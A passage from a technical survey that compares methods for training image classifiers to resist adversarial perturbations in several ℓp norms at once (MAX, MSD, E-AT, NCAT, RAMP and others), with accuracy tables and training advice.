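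On MNIST, Maini and colleagues used the same radii and architecture as Tramèr and Boneh, but MAX scored 42.1% instead of 52.4%, and AVG scored 34.9% instead of 49.9%. They attribute the drops to their test, which used more attacks, and say that up to ten restarts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points on all their models. Their MSD network scored 65.2% when they imitated the 2019 test and 58.4% in their own. This 6.8-point difference is smaller than the drop for either MAX or AVG, so differences in training must account for the rest.

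Maini and colleagues' imitation of Tramèr and Boneh's test was probably also too lenient. They ran it without restarts, saying that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention any, but Tramèr and Boneh report using 40 restarts of their gradient attacks on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10. The 65.2% for MSD is therefore not comparable with Tramèr and Boneh's 52.4% for MAX. MSD's 58.4% in the harder test is a safer figure to compare, and it is still six points higher. On CIFAR-10, MSD's 2.1-point lead at the 2019 radii is weak evidence that it is better, because the test used no restarts and only 1,000 images.

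Both papers measured ℓ1 robustness, and therefore union robustness, with attacks that Croce and Hein showed in 2021 to be weak. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 figures don't depend on those attacks. On CIFAR-10, the 2020 AVG and MSD models were level in ℓ1 under Croce and Hein's stronger test, so MSD's advantage on the union comes from its higher ℓ∞ accuracy, 48.0% against 42.5%. Both papers also used the weak attacks in training, so the 2019 and 2020 models were probably less robust in ℓ1 than the same methods could have made them.

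### Choosing among the three

For a defender who cares about union accuracy, AVG has the wrong objective, which leaves MAX and MSD. Later tests with a stronger ℓ1 attack found almost equal union accuracy for the two on CIFAR-10, which suggests that much of MSD's early lead came from handling weak attacks better. With accuracy this close, MSD is the better default because it needs about a third less computation. MAX is simpler to implement from existing single-norm attacks, and it lets each attack use its own number of steps, which matters if ℓ1 needs many more than ℓ∞.

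AVG suits a defender who faces a mixture of attacks and wants good average accuracy, or wants to lose as little clean accuracy as possible. In the 2020 experiments, it had 84.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 3.5 points more than MAX or MSD.

The ℓ1 training attack probably matters more than the choice of method. It should use the exact projection and vary the number of values it changes. Recording how often each norm's attack produces the perturbation used for training is also useful. If one norm's attack produces nearly all of them in MAX, the attacks in the other norms may be too weak, and strengthening them is better than changing the radii. In MSD, the trainer can try adjusting the step sizes first.

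The trainer should also measure union accuracy on held-out images after each epoch and keep the best model, since the 100% training accuracy of the 2019 models shows that training accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on new images. On data like MNIST, this check should include a decision-based attack, because otherwise it may select the network with the strongest gradient masking.

Dropping the ℓ2 attack reduces the computation needed for any of the three methods. When Maini and colleagues tried this with MSD on MNIST, accuracy fell by 2 points against ℓ2 attacks and by 1 point against both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. They tested only with PGD, which is unreliable on MNIST, so the true loss of robustness may be larger.

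## Cutting the cost: sampling one norm at a time and fine-tuning robust models

Training with MAX or AVG takes about three times as much compute as training against one norm, and MSD takes about twice as much. Attacking each batch in only one norm removes nearly all of this extra compute. Fine-tuning a model that is already robust to perturbations in one norm also shortens training from dozens of epochs to a few.

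### One norm per batch

Madaan, Shin and Hwang proposed stochastic adversarial training (SAT) in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020). For each batch, SAT picks ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ with equal probability, runs the attack in that norm only, and updates the weights on the perturbed images.

SAT is a noisy version of AVG that needs less computation. On a given batch, AVG averages the weight updates from the three norms, while SAT applies one of the three, each with probability 1/3. SAT's expected update is therefore the same as AVG's, so the two methods should produce similar models.

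Extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), which Croce and Hein introduced in 2022, draws only from ℓ1 and ℓ∞. It relies on their conjecture that robustness in these two norms also covers the ℓ2 ball. E-AT keeps a running average of the robust error in each norm, meaning the share of training images that the model misclassifies after the attack. The probability of attacking the next batch in ℓp, where p is 1 or ∞, is

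$$\frac{\text{rerr}_p}{\text{rerr}_1 + \text{rerr}_\infty}$$

The averages start afresh at each epoch. They use only the attacks that training runs anyway, so they cost nothing extra.

Suppose E-AT starts from an ℓ∞-trained network with robust accuracies of 48.1% in ℓ∞ and 7.7% in ℓ1. If the training errors match these accuracies, they are 51.9% and 92.3%, so E-AT chooses an ℓ1 attack with probability 92.3/(92.3 + 51.9), or 64%. Once the accuracies reach 44.3% in ℓ∞ and 48.7% in ℓ1, the errors are 55.7% and 51.3%, and the probability falls to 48%.

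E-AT's adaptive sampling odds are a mild correction with a small benefit. After three epochs of fine-tuning from an ℓ∞-trained model, E-AT and a version with equal odds both reached 42.2% union accuracy. The adaptive odds added 0.5 points when starting from an ℓ2-trained model and 0.7 from an ℓ1-trained one, about the size of the variation between runs.

E-AT chooses one norm for each batch, whereas MAX chooses one for each image. In Croce and Hein's MAX training, the ℓ∞ perturbation had the highest loss three to four times as often as the ℓ1 perturbation. E-AT splits its batches much more evenly between the two norms, so its models should have higher ℓ1 accuracy and lower ℓ∞ accuracy than MAX models.

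### Five methods under one test

Croce and Hein fine-tuned one ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for three epochs with each method, using five random seeds and the usual radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. The union column includes the standard deviation over the seeds.

| Method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 151 s |
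| SAT | 83.5% | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% ± 0.3 | 161 s |
| AVG | 84.2% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 40.6% ± 0.4 | 479 s |
| MAX | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% ± 0.6 | 466 s |
| MSD | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% ± 0.2 | 306 s |
| E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% ± 0.8 | 160 s |

SAT and AVG are close in every column, as expected. MSD leads E-AT by only 0.4 points, half the standard deviation of E-AT's runs, so this test doesn't show which of MAX, MSD and E-AT is best. MSD's 1.6-point lead over SAT is several times the spread of either method and is probably real for this starting model. The spread reflects only the randomness of fine-tuning, because every run began from the same network.

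The ranking of the methods depends on the starting model. From an ℓ1-trained network, MAX and MSD both reached 41.5% union accuracy, ahead of E-AT (40.3%), AVG (38.5%) and SAT (38.2%). From an ℓ2-trained network, the order was MAX (40.0%), E-AT (39.4%), MSD (39.0%), SAT (37.2%) and AVG (36.8%). All five methods did best when they started from the ℓ∞-trained network.

The comparison isn't entirely like for like, because SAT and E-AT trained with APGD in every norm, while AVG, MAX and MSD trained with ordinary PGD and, in ℓ1, with SLIDE. Training with a better ℓ1 attack might help MAX and MSD, but not by much unless their ℓ∞ accuracy also rose. Union accuracy can't exceed ℓ∞ accuracy, and MAX's is only 3.0 points below that limit.

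### What the ℓ∞ loss says about the price

Every method lost 2.9 to 4.8 points of ℓ∞ accuracy but gained 38 to 41 points of ℓ1 accuracy and 7 to 9 points of ℓ2 accuracy. This trade-off benefits a defender who expects all three attacks, but a defender who expects only ℓ∞ attacks would just lose accuracy.

Three epochs is a short run, so some of the loss might be temporary. Croce and Hein tested this by fine-tuning an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 with E-AT for longer. From 3 to 15 epochs, clean accuracy rose from 82.3% to 84.6%, ℓ1 accuracy from 48.0% to 52.1% and union accuracy from 41.2% to 43.2%. The ℓ∞ accuracy was 45.2% after 5 epochs and 44.9% after 15, about three points below its initial 48.1%.

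Training from random weights gives a similar gap in ℓ∞ robust accuracy between MAX and ℓ∞ training, 2.4 points for a ResNet-18 and 3.6 points for a WideResNet-28-10 (48.4% against 52.0%). A loss of two to five points therefore seems typical for networks of this size, although a weakness shared by the training methods could also explain it.

### Training from random weights

Croce and Hein also trained two architectures from scratch with each method, three runs apiece.

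| Method | ResNet-18 union | Time per epoch | WideResNet-28-10 union | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 40.4% | 161 s | 45.7% | 925 s |
| AVG | 40.1% | 479 s | 45.1% | 2,771 s |
| MAX | 44.0% | 466 s | 47.4% | 2,479 s |
| MSD | 43.9% | 306 s | 46.9% | 1,554 s |
| E-AT | 42.4% | 160 s | 46.4% | 921 s |

MAX and MSD have the highest union accuracy here, about 1.5 points above E-AT on the small network and 0.5 to 1.0 points above it on the larger one. E-AT has higher average accuracy than either (54.2% against 53.4% on the ResNet-18), which is consistent with sampling one norm per batch.

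For a fixed amount of compute, a defender with enough memory does better training a larger network with E-AT than a smaller one with MAX. MAX on the ResNet-18 took 80 epochs of 466 seconds, or about 10.4 hours, and reached 44.0%. E-AT on the WideResNet took 30 epochs of 921 seconds, or about 7.7 hours, and reached 46.4%.

Multi-norm training also helped against attacks that none of the models trained on. Croce and Hein tested the WideResNets against the eight non-ℓp attacks described earlier, such as adversarial snow and changes to 18 pixels. The E-AT model classified 15.9% of images correctly under all eight attacks and the MAX model 15.3%, compared with 8.6% for the best single-norm model.

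### Larger networks on CIFAR-10

Fine-tuning matters most for networks that are slow to train. A WideResNet-70-16, the largest network Croce and Hein used, takes over 10,000 seconds per epoch with extra data, so three epochs take more than eight hours on one graphics card. They fine-tuned five published ℓ∞-trained models for three epochs with E-AT and tested each on 1,000 images. An asterisk marks models trained on extra data.

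| Starting network | ℓ∞ before | ℓ∞ after | ℓ1 before | ℓ1 after | Union after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50.9% | 46.0% | 5.0% | 49.2% | 43.4% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 56.6% | 49.3% | 8.5% | 51.2% | 46.2% |
| WideResNet-28-10* (Carmon and co-authors) | 59.1% | 52.6% | 8.0% | 54.0% | 48.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10* (Gowal and co-authors) | 62.9% | 53.9% | 10.8% | 56.9% | 50.1% |
| WideResNet-70-16* (Gowal and co-authors) | 65.6% | 54.3% | 8.1% | 58.3% | 51.2% |

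The 51.2% union accuracy was the best reported at these radii in 2022. *RAMP* reached 53.3% in 2024 with the same architecture and extra data.

Networks with higher ℓ∞ accuracy lost more of it during fine-tuning. The ResNet-50 lost 4.9 points and the largest network lost 11.3, which cut the larger network's lead from 14.7 points to 8.3. Some of this loss probably comes from the short run. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned an ℓ2-trained WideResNet-70-16 for three epochs against ℓ∞ alone, it reached 58.5% in ℓ∞, still 7.1 points below the fully trained ℓ∞ model.

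### One epoch on ImageNet

In 2022, Croce and Hein published what were, to their knowledge, the first ImageNet models with multi-norm robustness. They fine-tuned existing models for one epoch with E-AT, using 5 attack steps for ℓ∞ and 15 for ℓ1, which needs more. An epoch of E-AT took about 13.5 hours, compared with 6 for ℓ∞ training and 20 for ℓ1 training. The radii were 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 255 for ℓ1. Each cell gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

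| Starting model | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞-trained | 62.9 → 58.0% | 29.8 → 27.3% | 17.7 → 41.1% | 0.0 → 24.0% | 0.0 → 21.7% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2-trained | 58.7 → 56.7% | 25.0 → 26.7% | 40.5 → 41.0% | 14.0 → 25.4% | 13.5 → 23.1% |
| DeiT-S, ℓ∞-trained | 66.4 → 62.6% | 35.6 → 32.2% | 40.1 → 46.1% | 3.1 → 24.8% | 3.1 → 23.6% |
| XCiT-S, ℓ∞-trained | 72.8 → 68.0% | 41.7 → 36.4% | 45.3 → 51.3% | 2.7 → 28.4% | 2.7 → 26.7% |

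At these radii ℓ1, rather than ℓ∞, is the hardest norm. This may explain why the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50, which already had some ℓ1 robustness, was a better starting point than the ℓ∞-trained one. E-AT also beat SAT by 2.3 points from the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 and by 2.0 from the ℓ2-trained one, compared with leads of 1.2 to 2.2 points on CIFAR-10. This is probably because SAT uses a third of its batches on ℓ2, which leaves few for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ in a short run.

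### Switching norms and forgetting the old one

Fine-tuning can also adapt a model trained for one norm to another, but the model quickly loses much of its original robustness. Croce and Hein fine-tuned the ℓ∞-trained WideResNet-70-16 against ℓ1 alone for three epochs. Its ℓ1 accuracy rose from 8.1% to 70.2%, almost ten points above the previous best published result, but its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 33.9%. Fine-tuning an ℓ1-trained ResNet-18 against ℓ∞ raised ℓ∞ accuracy from 22.0% to 44.2% and cut ℓ1 accuracy from 60.3% to 25.4%.

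The same WideResNet-70-16 lost only 11.3 points in ℓ∞ when fine-tuned with E-AT, because E-AT kept attacking in the original norm on roughly half of the batches.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, explain this forgetting with a second-order approximation. Suppose a model that resists one attack now trains on a second attack alone, which moves its weights by a distance s. The average loss over the two attacks changes by at most about

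$$-\,s\,\|g\|\cos\psi + \tfrac12 \lambda s^2$$

Here g is the gradient of the average loss, ψ is the angle between g and the gradient for the new attack, and λ is the largest curvature of the average loss. Under this approximation, the average loss is certain to fall only if s is less than 2‖g‖cos ψ/λ. With ‖g‖ = 1 and λ = 10, the safe distance is 0.1 for an angle of 60 degrees but only 0.017 for 85 degrees. If the gradients for the two attacks point in nearly opposite directions, even a few updates on one attack can exceed the safe distance. Drawing a new norm for every batch limits how far the weights move on one attack at a time.

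A defender may also face a new attack long after training. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) found that plain fine-tuning on new attacks lowered robustness to the earlier ones. They added a penalty on how far each attack moves the model's logits, its raw class scores. In over 100 combinations of attacks on three datasets, the penalty improved robust accuracy and added little training time.

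### Training with a single attack step

SAT and E-AT still need about ten attack steps per batch. *Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of ℓp Threat Models* (Sriramanan, Gor and Feizi, 2022) introduces NCAT, which needs only one. Training with one-step attacks is prone to catastrophic overfitting, which also affected ten-step SLIDE training, so most of the method is designed to prevent it.

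The training loss for a batch of images X with labels Y is

$$L_{CE}\big(f(X), Y\big) + \lambda\,\big\|f(X+\Delta) - f(X)\big\|_*$$

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss on the clean images, f gives the logits, Δ holds the perturbations, and λ weights the second term. The matrix f(X+Δ) − f(X) has one row per image and one column per class. Its nuclear norm ‖·‖* is the sum of its singular values, which is larger when the attack shifts the logits of different images in different directions. If the logits of two images both shift by (1, 0), the norm is 1.41. If one shifts by (1, 0) and the other by (0, 1), it is 2. The attack maximises a similar expression, with the cross-entropy on the perturbed images, so it favours varied perturbations. Training then reduces how much these perturbations change the model's output.

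Each batch goes through these steps:

1. Start from small random noise, and pick ℓ∞ or ℓ1 by alternating between them at a fixed frequency.
2. Take one attack step in that norm. In ℓ1, this means pushing the pixel values with the largest gradients all the way to 0 or 1 until the budget runs out.
3. Update the weights on the loss above, and keep a running average of the weights as the final model.

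The radius grows linearly from zero to its full size during training and stays there for the last few epochs. In ℓ1 experiments, standard one-step training collapsed early. The growing radius alone only delayed the collapse and the nuclear norm alone did not prevent it, but training with both was stable throughout.

On CIFAR-10 at the usual radii, the ResNet-18 reached 42.6% union accuracy with 80.3% clean accuracy. A larger λ raised union accuracy to 43.7% and lowered clean accuracy to 77.5%. Both union accuracies are close to the 44.0% for MAX. On a WideResNet-28-10, the method reached 44.6%, which is 1.8 points below E-AT and 2.8 below MAX.

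Sriramanan and colleagues measure computation in attack steps and list 50 for MSD. The MSD results in their tables come from Croce and Hein, who used 10 steps for every method, so the saving in computation is smaller than the tables suggest. Including the gradient for the weight update, E-AT needs about 11 gradient computations per batch and NCAT needs 2.

NCAT training against ℓ1 alone also gave surprisingly broad robustness. The ResNet-18 had 38.0% ℓ∞ accuracy, compared with 22.1% for ten-step ℓ1 training, but its ℓ1 accuracy was 3.6 points lower. How much robustness carries over from one norm to another therefore depends on the training loss as well as on the norms.

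### Cheaper training since 2025

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a study of single-step training against ℓ∞, shows why these methods need to be tested on several seeds. Its proposed method reached 49.6% ℓ∞ accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1.42 times the compute of the simplest one-step training. The same recipe with the standard one-step attack reached 49.3% on two seeds but collapsed on the third, a failure that a test on only one of the successful seeds would have missed.

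Wang and colleagues extended one-attack-per-batch training to 21 attacks, including the three usual ℓp attacks and others such as blur, fog and JPEG distortion. Their method, calibrated adversarial sampling (CAS), picks attacks more often when training on them has recently lowered the loss, both on those attacks and on the others, but it still tries neglected ones. They fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs. Averaged over CIFAR-10 and two other datasets, a run took about 47,200 seconds with AVG and 2,390 with SAT, but their average accuracies over the three ℓp attacks on CIFAR-10 were similar, at 53.5% for AVG and 53.8% for SAT. CAS took about as long as SAT and scored 52.9%, so it did not improve ℓp robustness. Cycling through the attacks in a fixed order scored 54.0%. Their main comparison reports average accuracy instead of union accuracy, so it is less useful to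 a defender facing a worst-case attacker.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, trained networks for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, drawing either ℓ∞ or ℓ1 for each batch. On a WideResNet-34-20, this took 51 hours 59 minutes, about as long as training on ℓ∞ alone (51 hours 47 minutes) or ℓ1 alone (52 hours 18 minutes). They mainly compare optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. SGD is the usual choice, Muon equalises the size of each update across directions, and SAM looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. The table compares each run's best checkpoint with its last.

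| Network and optimiser | ℓ∞, best → last | ℓ1, best → last | Union, best → last |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 40.8 → 35.8% | 52.2 → 48.0% | 40.4 → 35.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10, SGD | 38.2 → 32.0% | 50.5 → 43.7% | 37.7 → 31.4% |
| WideResNet-34-10, SAM | 41.0 → 40.9% | 52.8 → 52.7% | 40.6 → 40.5% |
| WideResNet-34-20, Muon | 40.0 → 37.9% | 47.7 → 11.1% | 39.2 → 11.1% |

The accuracies are below those Croce and Hein reached in 2022 with smaller networks, so this training recipe is probably not well tuned. Late in the Muon run, ℓ1 accuracy collapsed while ℓ∞ accuracy fell by only 2.1 points and clean accuracy rose from 76.4% to 86.5%. Anyone who monitored only clean and ℓ∞ accuracy would have kept a model with almost no ℓ1 robustness. SAM avoided the decline but took 12% longer than Muon in the one timing Yan and colleagues give for both.

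### Fine-tuning or training from scratch

Fine-tuning is the better choice when a strong single-norm model already exists, especially a large one trained on extra data. On the ResNet-18, three epochs of E-AT fine-tuning gave 42.2% union accuracy, compared with 42.4% for E-AT training from scratch. With MAX, training from scratch gave 1.8 points more than fine-tuning but took about 27 times as many epochs.

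Training from scratch makes sense when no robust model exists for the data or when one or two more points of accuracy justify the extra computation. Fine-tuning a non-robust model works poorly. Three epochs of E-AT on a non-robust ResNet-18 cut clean accuracy from 94.4% to 66.6% and reached only 29.8% union accuracy. Even after 15 epochs, clean accuracy was 76.0% and union accuracy was 40.0%.

The following checks catch most losses during fine-tuning:

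- Measure robust accuracy in all three norms before starting, to have a baseline for the losses.
- As with MAX and MSD, keep the checkpoint with the best union accuracy on held-out images. Yan and colleagues selected by ℓ∞ accuracy, which says little about ℓ1.
- Decide in advance how much accuracy in the original norm may fall. Losses of 3 to 5 points in ℓ∞ were normal for a ResNet-18, and up to 11 for the largest networks.
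- If the loss is too large, attack in the original norm more often or lower the learning rate.

E-AT's running errors give an early warning without extra computation, but they are measured with the training attack, so they can stay low while the model overfits to that attack. Checking robustness still requires a separate attack with more steps.

### When leaving out ℓ2 is unsafe

E-AT saves computation by skipping ℓ2 training, which relies on the hull radius being at least as large as the ℓ2 radius. On MNIST, with radii of 0.3 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ1, the hull radius is only 1.74. Croce and Hein found that E-AT reached 56.4% ℓ2 accuracy, compared with 65.7% for SAT, which also trains on ℓ2. Union accuracy was 50.6% for E-AT and 53.9% for SAT, though E-AT's results varied by about four points between runs.

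Fine-tuning recovered the ℓ2 robustness without using any ℓ2 attacks. Five epochs of E-AT, with the radii enlarged to 0.33 for ℓ∞ and 14 for ℓ1, gave an ℓ2-trained network 65.9% ℓ2 accuracy and 56.2% union accuracy. The enlarged radii raise the hull radius to 2.16. Training from random weights with these radii made union accuracy worse, probably because the task became too hard to learn.

The hull is also too small in the ImageNet-100 test by Sriramanan and colleagues. The radii were 4/255 for ℓ∞, 255 for ℓ1 and 1200/255 (about 4.7) for ℓ2, but the hull covers ℓ2 perturbations only up to radius 2. Their ResNet-18, trained only on ℓ∞ and ℓ1, had 45.7% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, 46.8% against ℓ1, 41.9% against ℓ2 and 41.5% on the union, so nearly every image that failed any attack failed the ℓ2 attack. The simplest remedy in such cases is to add ℓ2 to the norms that training samples from,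 as SAT does, since the compute per batch stays about the same.

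## Reducing the conflict between norms during training

When a model that is robust to perturbations in one norm is trained on a second, its accuracy against the first drops. Since 2024, researchers have tried to reduce this drop by changing the training loss, the weight updates or the network itself.

*RAMP*, by Enyi Jiang and Gagandeep Singh, changes both the loss and the updates. The method is motivated by how early a model loses robustness in fine-tuning. Jiang and Singh fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained model and measured its robustness on the CIFAR-10 training images. One epoch of either ℓ1 training or E-AT removed much of its ℓ∞ robustness. After one epoch of RAMP, union accuracy was 14% higher than after E-AT and 28% higher than after ℓ1 training.

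Most of this lead disappears later. After three epochs, RAMP had 42.9% union accuracy on test images and E-AT had 42.2%.

### Pairing the outputs under two attacks

Let q be the norm that the model already resists and r the norm it is learning. For each batch, RAMP's loss takes four steps:

1. Attack every image in both norms with APGD, and record the model's class probabilities p_q and p_r on the two perturbed versions.
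2. Select the images that the model still classifies correctly under the ℓq attack.
3. On the selected images only, measure how far p_r is from p_q.
4. Add this distance to a MAX loss over the two norms.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the n_c selected images, with j running over the classes:

$$L_{KL} = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}\sum_j p_{q,i}[j]\,\log\frac{p_{q,i}[j]}{p_{r,i}[j]}, \qquad L = L_{max} + \lambda L_{KL}$$

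Suppose the first class is correct, and the model gives an image the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) under the ℓ∞ attack and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) under the ℓ1 attack. The KL divergence between the two outputs is 0.37. If training moves the ℓ1 output to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the divergence falls to 0.03 and the model classifies the image correctly under both attacks. The loss excludes images that the model already misclassifies under the ℓ∞ attack, because matching a wrong prediction would not improve robustness.

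The choice of distance has little effect on union accuracy. In fine-tuning runs with λ = 1.5, union accuracy was 43.1% with the KL divergence, 43.5% with squared error and 42.9% with cosine similarity. A larger λ lowers clean accuracy.

The effect of the pairing is clearest on a WideResNet-70-16. E-AT and RAMP gave it almost the same accuracy in ℓ∞ (54.4% and 54.7%) and ℓ1 (58.0% and 57.9%), but union accuracy was 51.6% with E-AT and 53.3% with RAMP, because more of the images that withstood one attack also withstood the others. The gap between the lowest single-norm accuracy and union accuracy was 2.8 points with E-AT and 1.4 with RAMP. It also shrank on the four other CIFAR-10 networks that Jiang and Singh fine-tuned. Better agreement between norms can recover only this gap, so gains of more than 1.4 points on the largest network would require higher accuracy in the hardest norm.

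### Choosing the pair of norms

RAMP trains on attacks in only two norms. To choose them, Jiang and Singh train one model against each norm, measure its robust accuracy in that norm, and take the two norms with the lowest accuracy. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, these are ℓ∞ and ℓ1. With ε∞ reduced to 2/255 they are ℓ1 and ℓ2, and with ε2 raised to 1.5 they are ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

The rule agrees with the geometry. At ε∞ = 2/255 the ℓ2 ball contains the ℓ∞ ball, and at ε2 = 1.5 the convex hull of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls is far too small to cover the ℓ2 ball. E-AT always trains on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, so it does badly when ℓ2 is the hardest norm.

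| Radii (ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞) | Training | E-AT | MAX | RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 0.5, 2/255 | from scratch | 55.4% | 56.4% | 59.1% |
| 12, 0.5, 2/255 | fine-tuning | 57.9% | 60.0% | 60.1% |
| 12, 1.5, 8/255 | from scratch | 25.5% | 35.6% | 37.1% |
| 12, 1.5, 8/255 | fine-tuning | 31.5% | 36.6% | 36.9% |

These are union accuracies for a ResNet-18. RAMP's large leads over E-AT at ε2 = 1.5 come mostly from attacking in the right norm, which MAX also does. RAMP leads MAX by 0.1 and 0.3 points in fine-tuning and by 2.7 and 1.5 points in training from scratch. Fine-tuning uses only the pairing loss, while training from scratch also uses the second part of the method, so that part may contribute more of the gain than the pairing loss.

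### Adding part of the clean update

The second part of RAMP draws on ordinary training. Jiang and Singh found that a network which first trained on clean images for 50 epochs ended up with higher clean and ℓ∞ accuracy after adversarial training than one that started from random weights. They therefore add some clean training to every epoch:

1. Start from the current weights f and train one copy for an epoch on clean images and another on adversarial ones.
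2. Subtract f from each copy, which gives a clean update g_n and an adversarial update g_a.
3. In each layer, compute the cosine of the angle between the two updates.
4. If the cosine is positive, multiply the clean update by it and call the result g_p. Otherwise set g_p to zero in that layer.
5. Combine the two:

$$f_{new} = f + \beta\,g_p + (1-\beta)\,g_a$$

Take a layer with two weights, where g_a = (4, 3), g_n = (5, 0) and β = 0.5, the value they use. The cosine is 0.8, so g_p = (4, 0) and the combined update is (4, 1.5). The step keeps the part of the adversarial update that clean training also favours and halves the rest. (A true projection would also multiply by the ratio of the two updates' lengths, which is 1 here. The paper's theory assumes that version.)

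In a layer where the cosine is negative, the new weights are halfway between the old ones and the adversarially trained ones. Some of the benefit may therefore come from averaging weights rather than from the clean images. Varying β changes both at once, so the published ablation can't separate their effects.

The technique adds little training time, with 6 seconds of clean training per epoch on a ResNet-18 compared with 78 for the adversarial part. It also helps when training against ℓ∞ alone, where it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.4% to 48.3% and clean accuracy from 84.2% to 84.5%. Because it improves adversarial training in general, a gain from it isn't evidence of less conflict between norms.

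### RAMP's results

The best-known result is Jiang and Singh's 53.3% union accuracy on CIFAR-10, from three epochs of fine-tuning at the usual radii. For comparison, they reran E-AT and evaluated it on the full test set. Croce and Hein's own E-AT results, published in 2022, apparently came from the same starting models but used 1,000 test images for the CIFAR-10 networks.

| Starting model | E-AT (2022) | E-AT, rerun (2024) | RAMP (2024) |
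|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 43.4% | 41.6% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-20 | 46.2% | 45.1% | 46.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10* (Carmon and co-authors) | 48.7% | 47.9% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10* (Gowal and co-authors) | 50.1% | 50.5% | 52.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16* | 51.2% | 51.6% | 53.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 21.7% | 17.8% | 20.9% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | 26.7% | 23.4% | 29.1% |

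RAMP beats the rerun of E-AT on every model but falls slightly short of the original E-AT figures on both ResNet-50s. Its largest lead on CIFAR-10, for Carmon's network, is the least certain because the paper's table lists the same RAMP accuracies for both WideResNet-28-10 models (55.9% in ℓ∞ and 74.7% in ℓ2), which may be a copying error.

RAMP's 53.3% union accuracy owes more to the network and the data than to the method. Moving from the ResNet-50 to the WideResNet-70-16 with extra data adds 10.0 points to the union accuracy of both RAMP and E-AT. On the largest network, RAMP is 1.7 points more accurate than E-AT.

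RAMP takes about twice as long per epoch as E-AT, so a fair comparison gives E-AT about twice as many epochs. On a ResNet-18, 5 epochs of RAMP reached 43.6% and 10 epochs of E-AT reached 42.8%, while 7 epochs of RAMP reached 43.8% and 15 of E-AT reached 43.2%. RAMP therefore leads by 0.6 to 0.8 points at about equal compute. After 15 epochs, RAMP reached 44.9%, slightly more than when trained from scratch, but its clean accuracy was 1.6 points lower than that of E-AT after 15 epochs.

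On ImageNet, RAMP did not remove the conflict. Compared with the rerun of E-AT, it raised the XCiT-S model's ℓ1 accuracy from 23.8% to 30.0%, but lowered ℓ∞ accuracy from 38.1% to 35.7% and clean accuracy from 68.4% to 66.0%. Since ℓ1 is the hardest norm there, this trade-off raises union accuracy. MAX might make a similar trade-off, but Jiang and Singh report only its training time, not its accuracy, for fine-tuning on ImageNet and on the larger CIFAR-10 networks.

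They did compare the two for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, using Croce and Hein's published results for MAX.

| Method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% ± 0.7 |
| RAMP, λ = 2 (the default) | 82.1% | 45.5% | 66.6% | 48.4% | 44.0% ± 0.2 |
| RAMP, λ = 5 | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% ± 0.6 |

The 44.6% in the paper's abstract comes from λ = 5, and its lead over MAX is within the variation between runs. At the default setting, RAMP has the same union accuracy as MAX and 1.7 points more clean accuracy. It is also faster, taking 157 seconds per epoch against 219 for MAX. The gain in clean accuracy is useful, but it concerns the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, not the one between norms.

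RAMP's results are weaker for a WideResNet-28-10 trained from scratch. It reached 44.6%, or 45.8% when combined with TRADES, a loss that also penalises differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed images. Croce and Hein reported 46.4% for E-AT and 47.4% for MAX. Jiang and Singh's E-AT run reached only 44.0%, so their training set-up for this network may have been worse than Croce and Hein's.

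RAMP's advantage extends to some attacks not used in training. With RAMP, the WideResNet-28-10 classified 26.1% of images correctly under every one of six unseen attacks, including fog, snow and changes to nine pixels, compared with 24.4% for MAX and 21.9% for E-AT. Jiang and colleagues later applied the idea of pairing two norms' outputs to certified training in their CURE methods.

### S2O: less correlated features

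S2O is a penalty that Gaojie Jin and colleagues added to several kinds of adversarial training, including RAMP. In *S2O* they treat a network's weights as random variables and prove a bound on its robust error on new data. The bound is tighter when the weights are less correlated, but it covers only ℓ2 perturbations, so it doesn't address the conflict between norms.

Computing the correlations directly would be too expensive. The penalty uses the activations a that feed the network's last layer, and takes the inverse of their second-moment matrix, rescaled so that every diagonal entry is 1:

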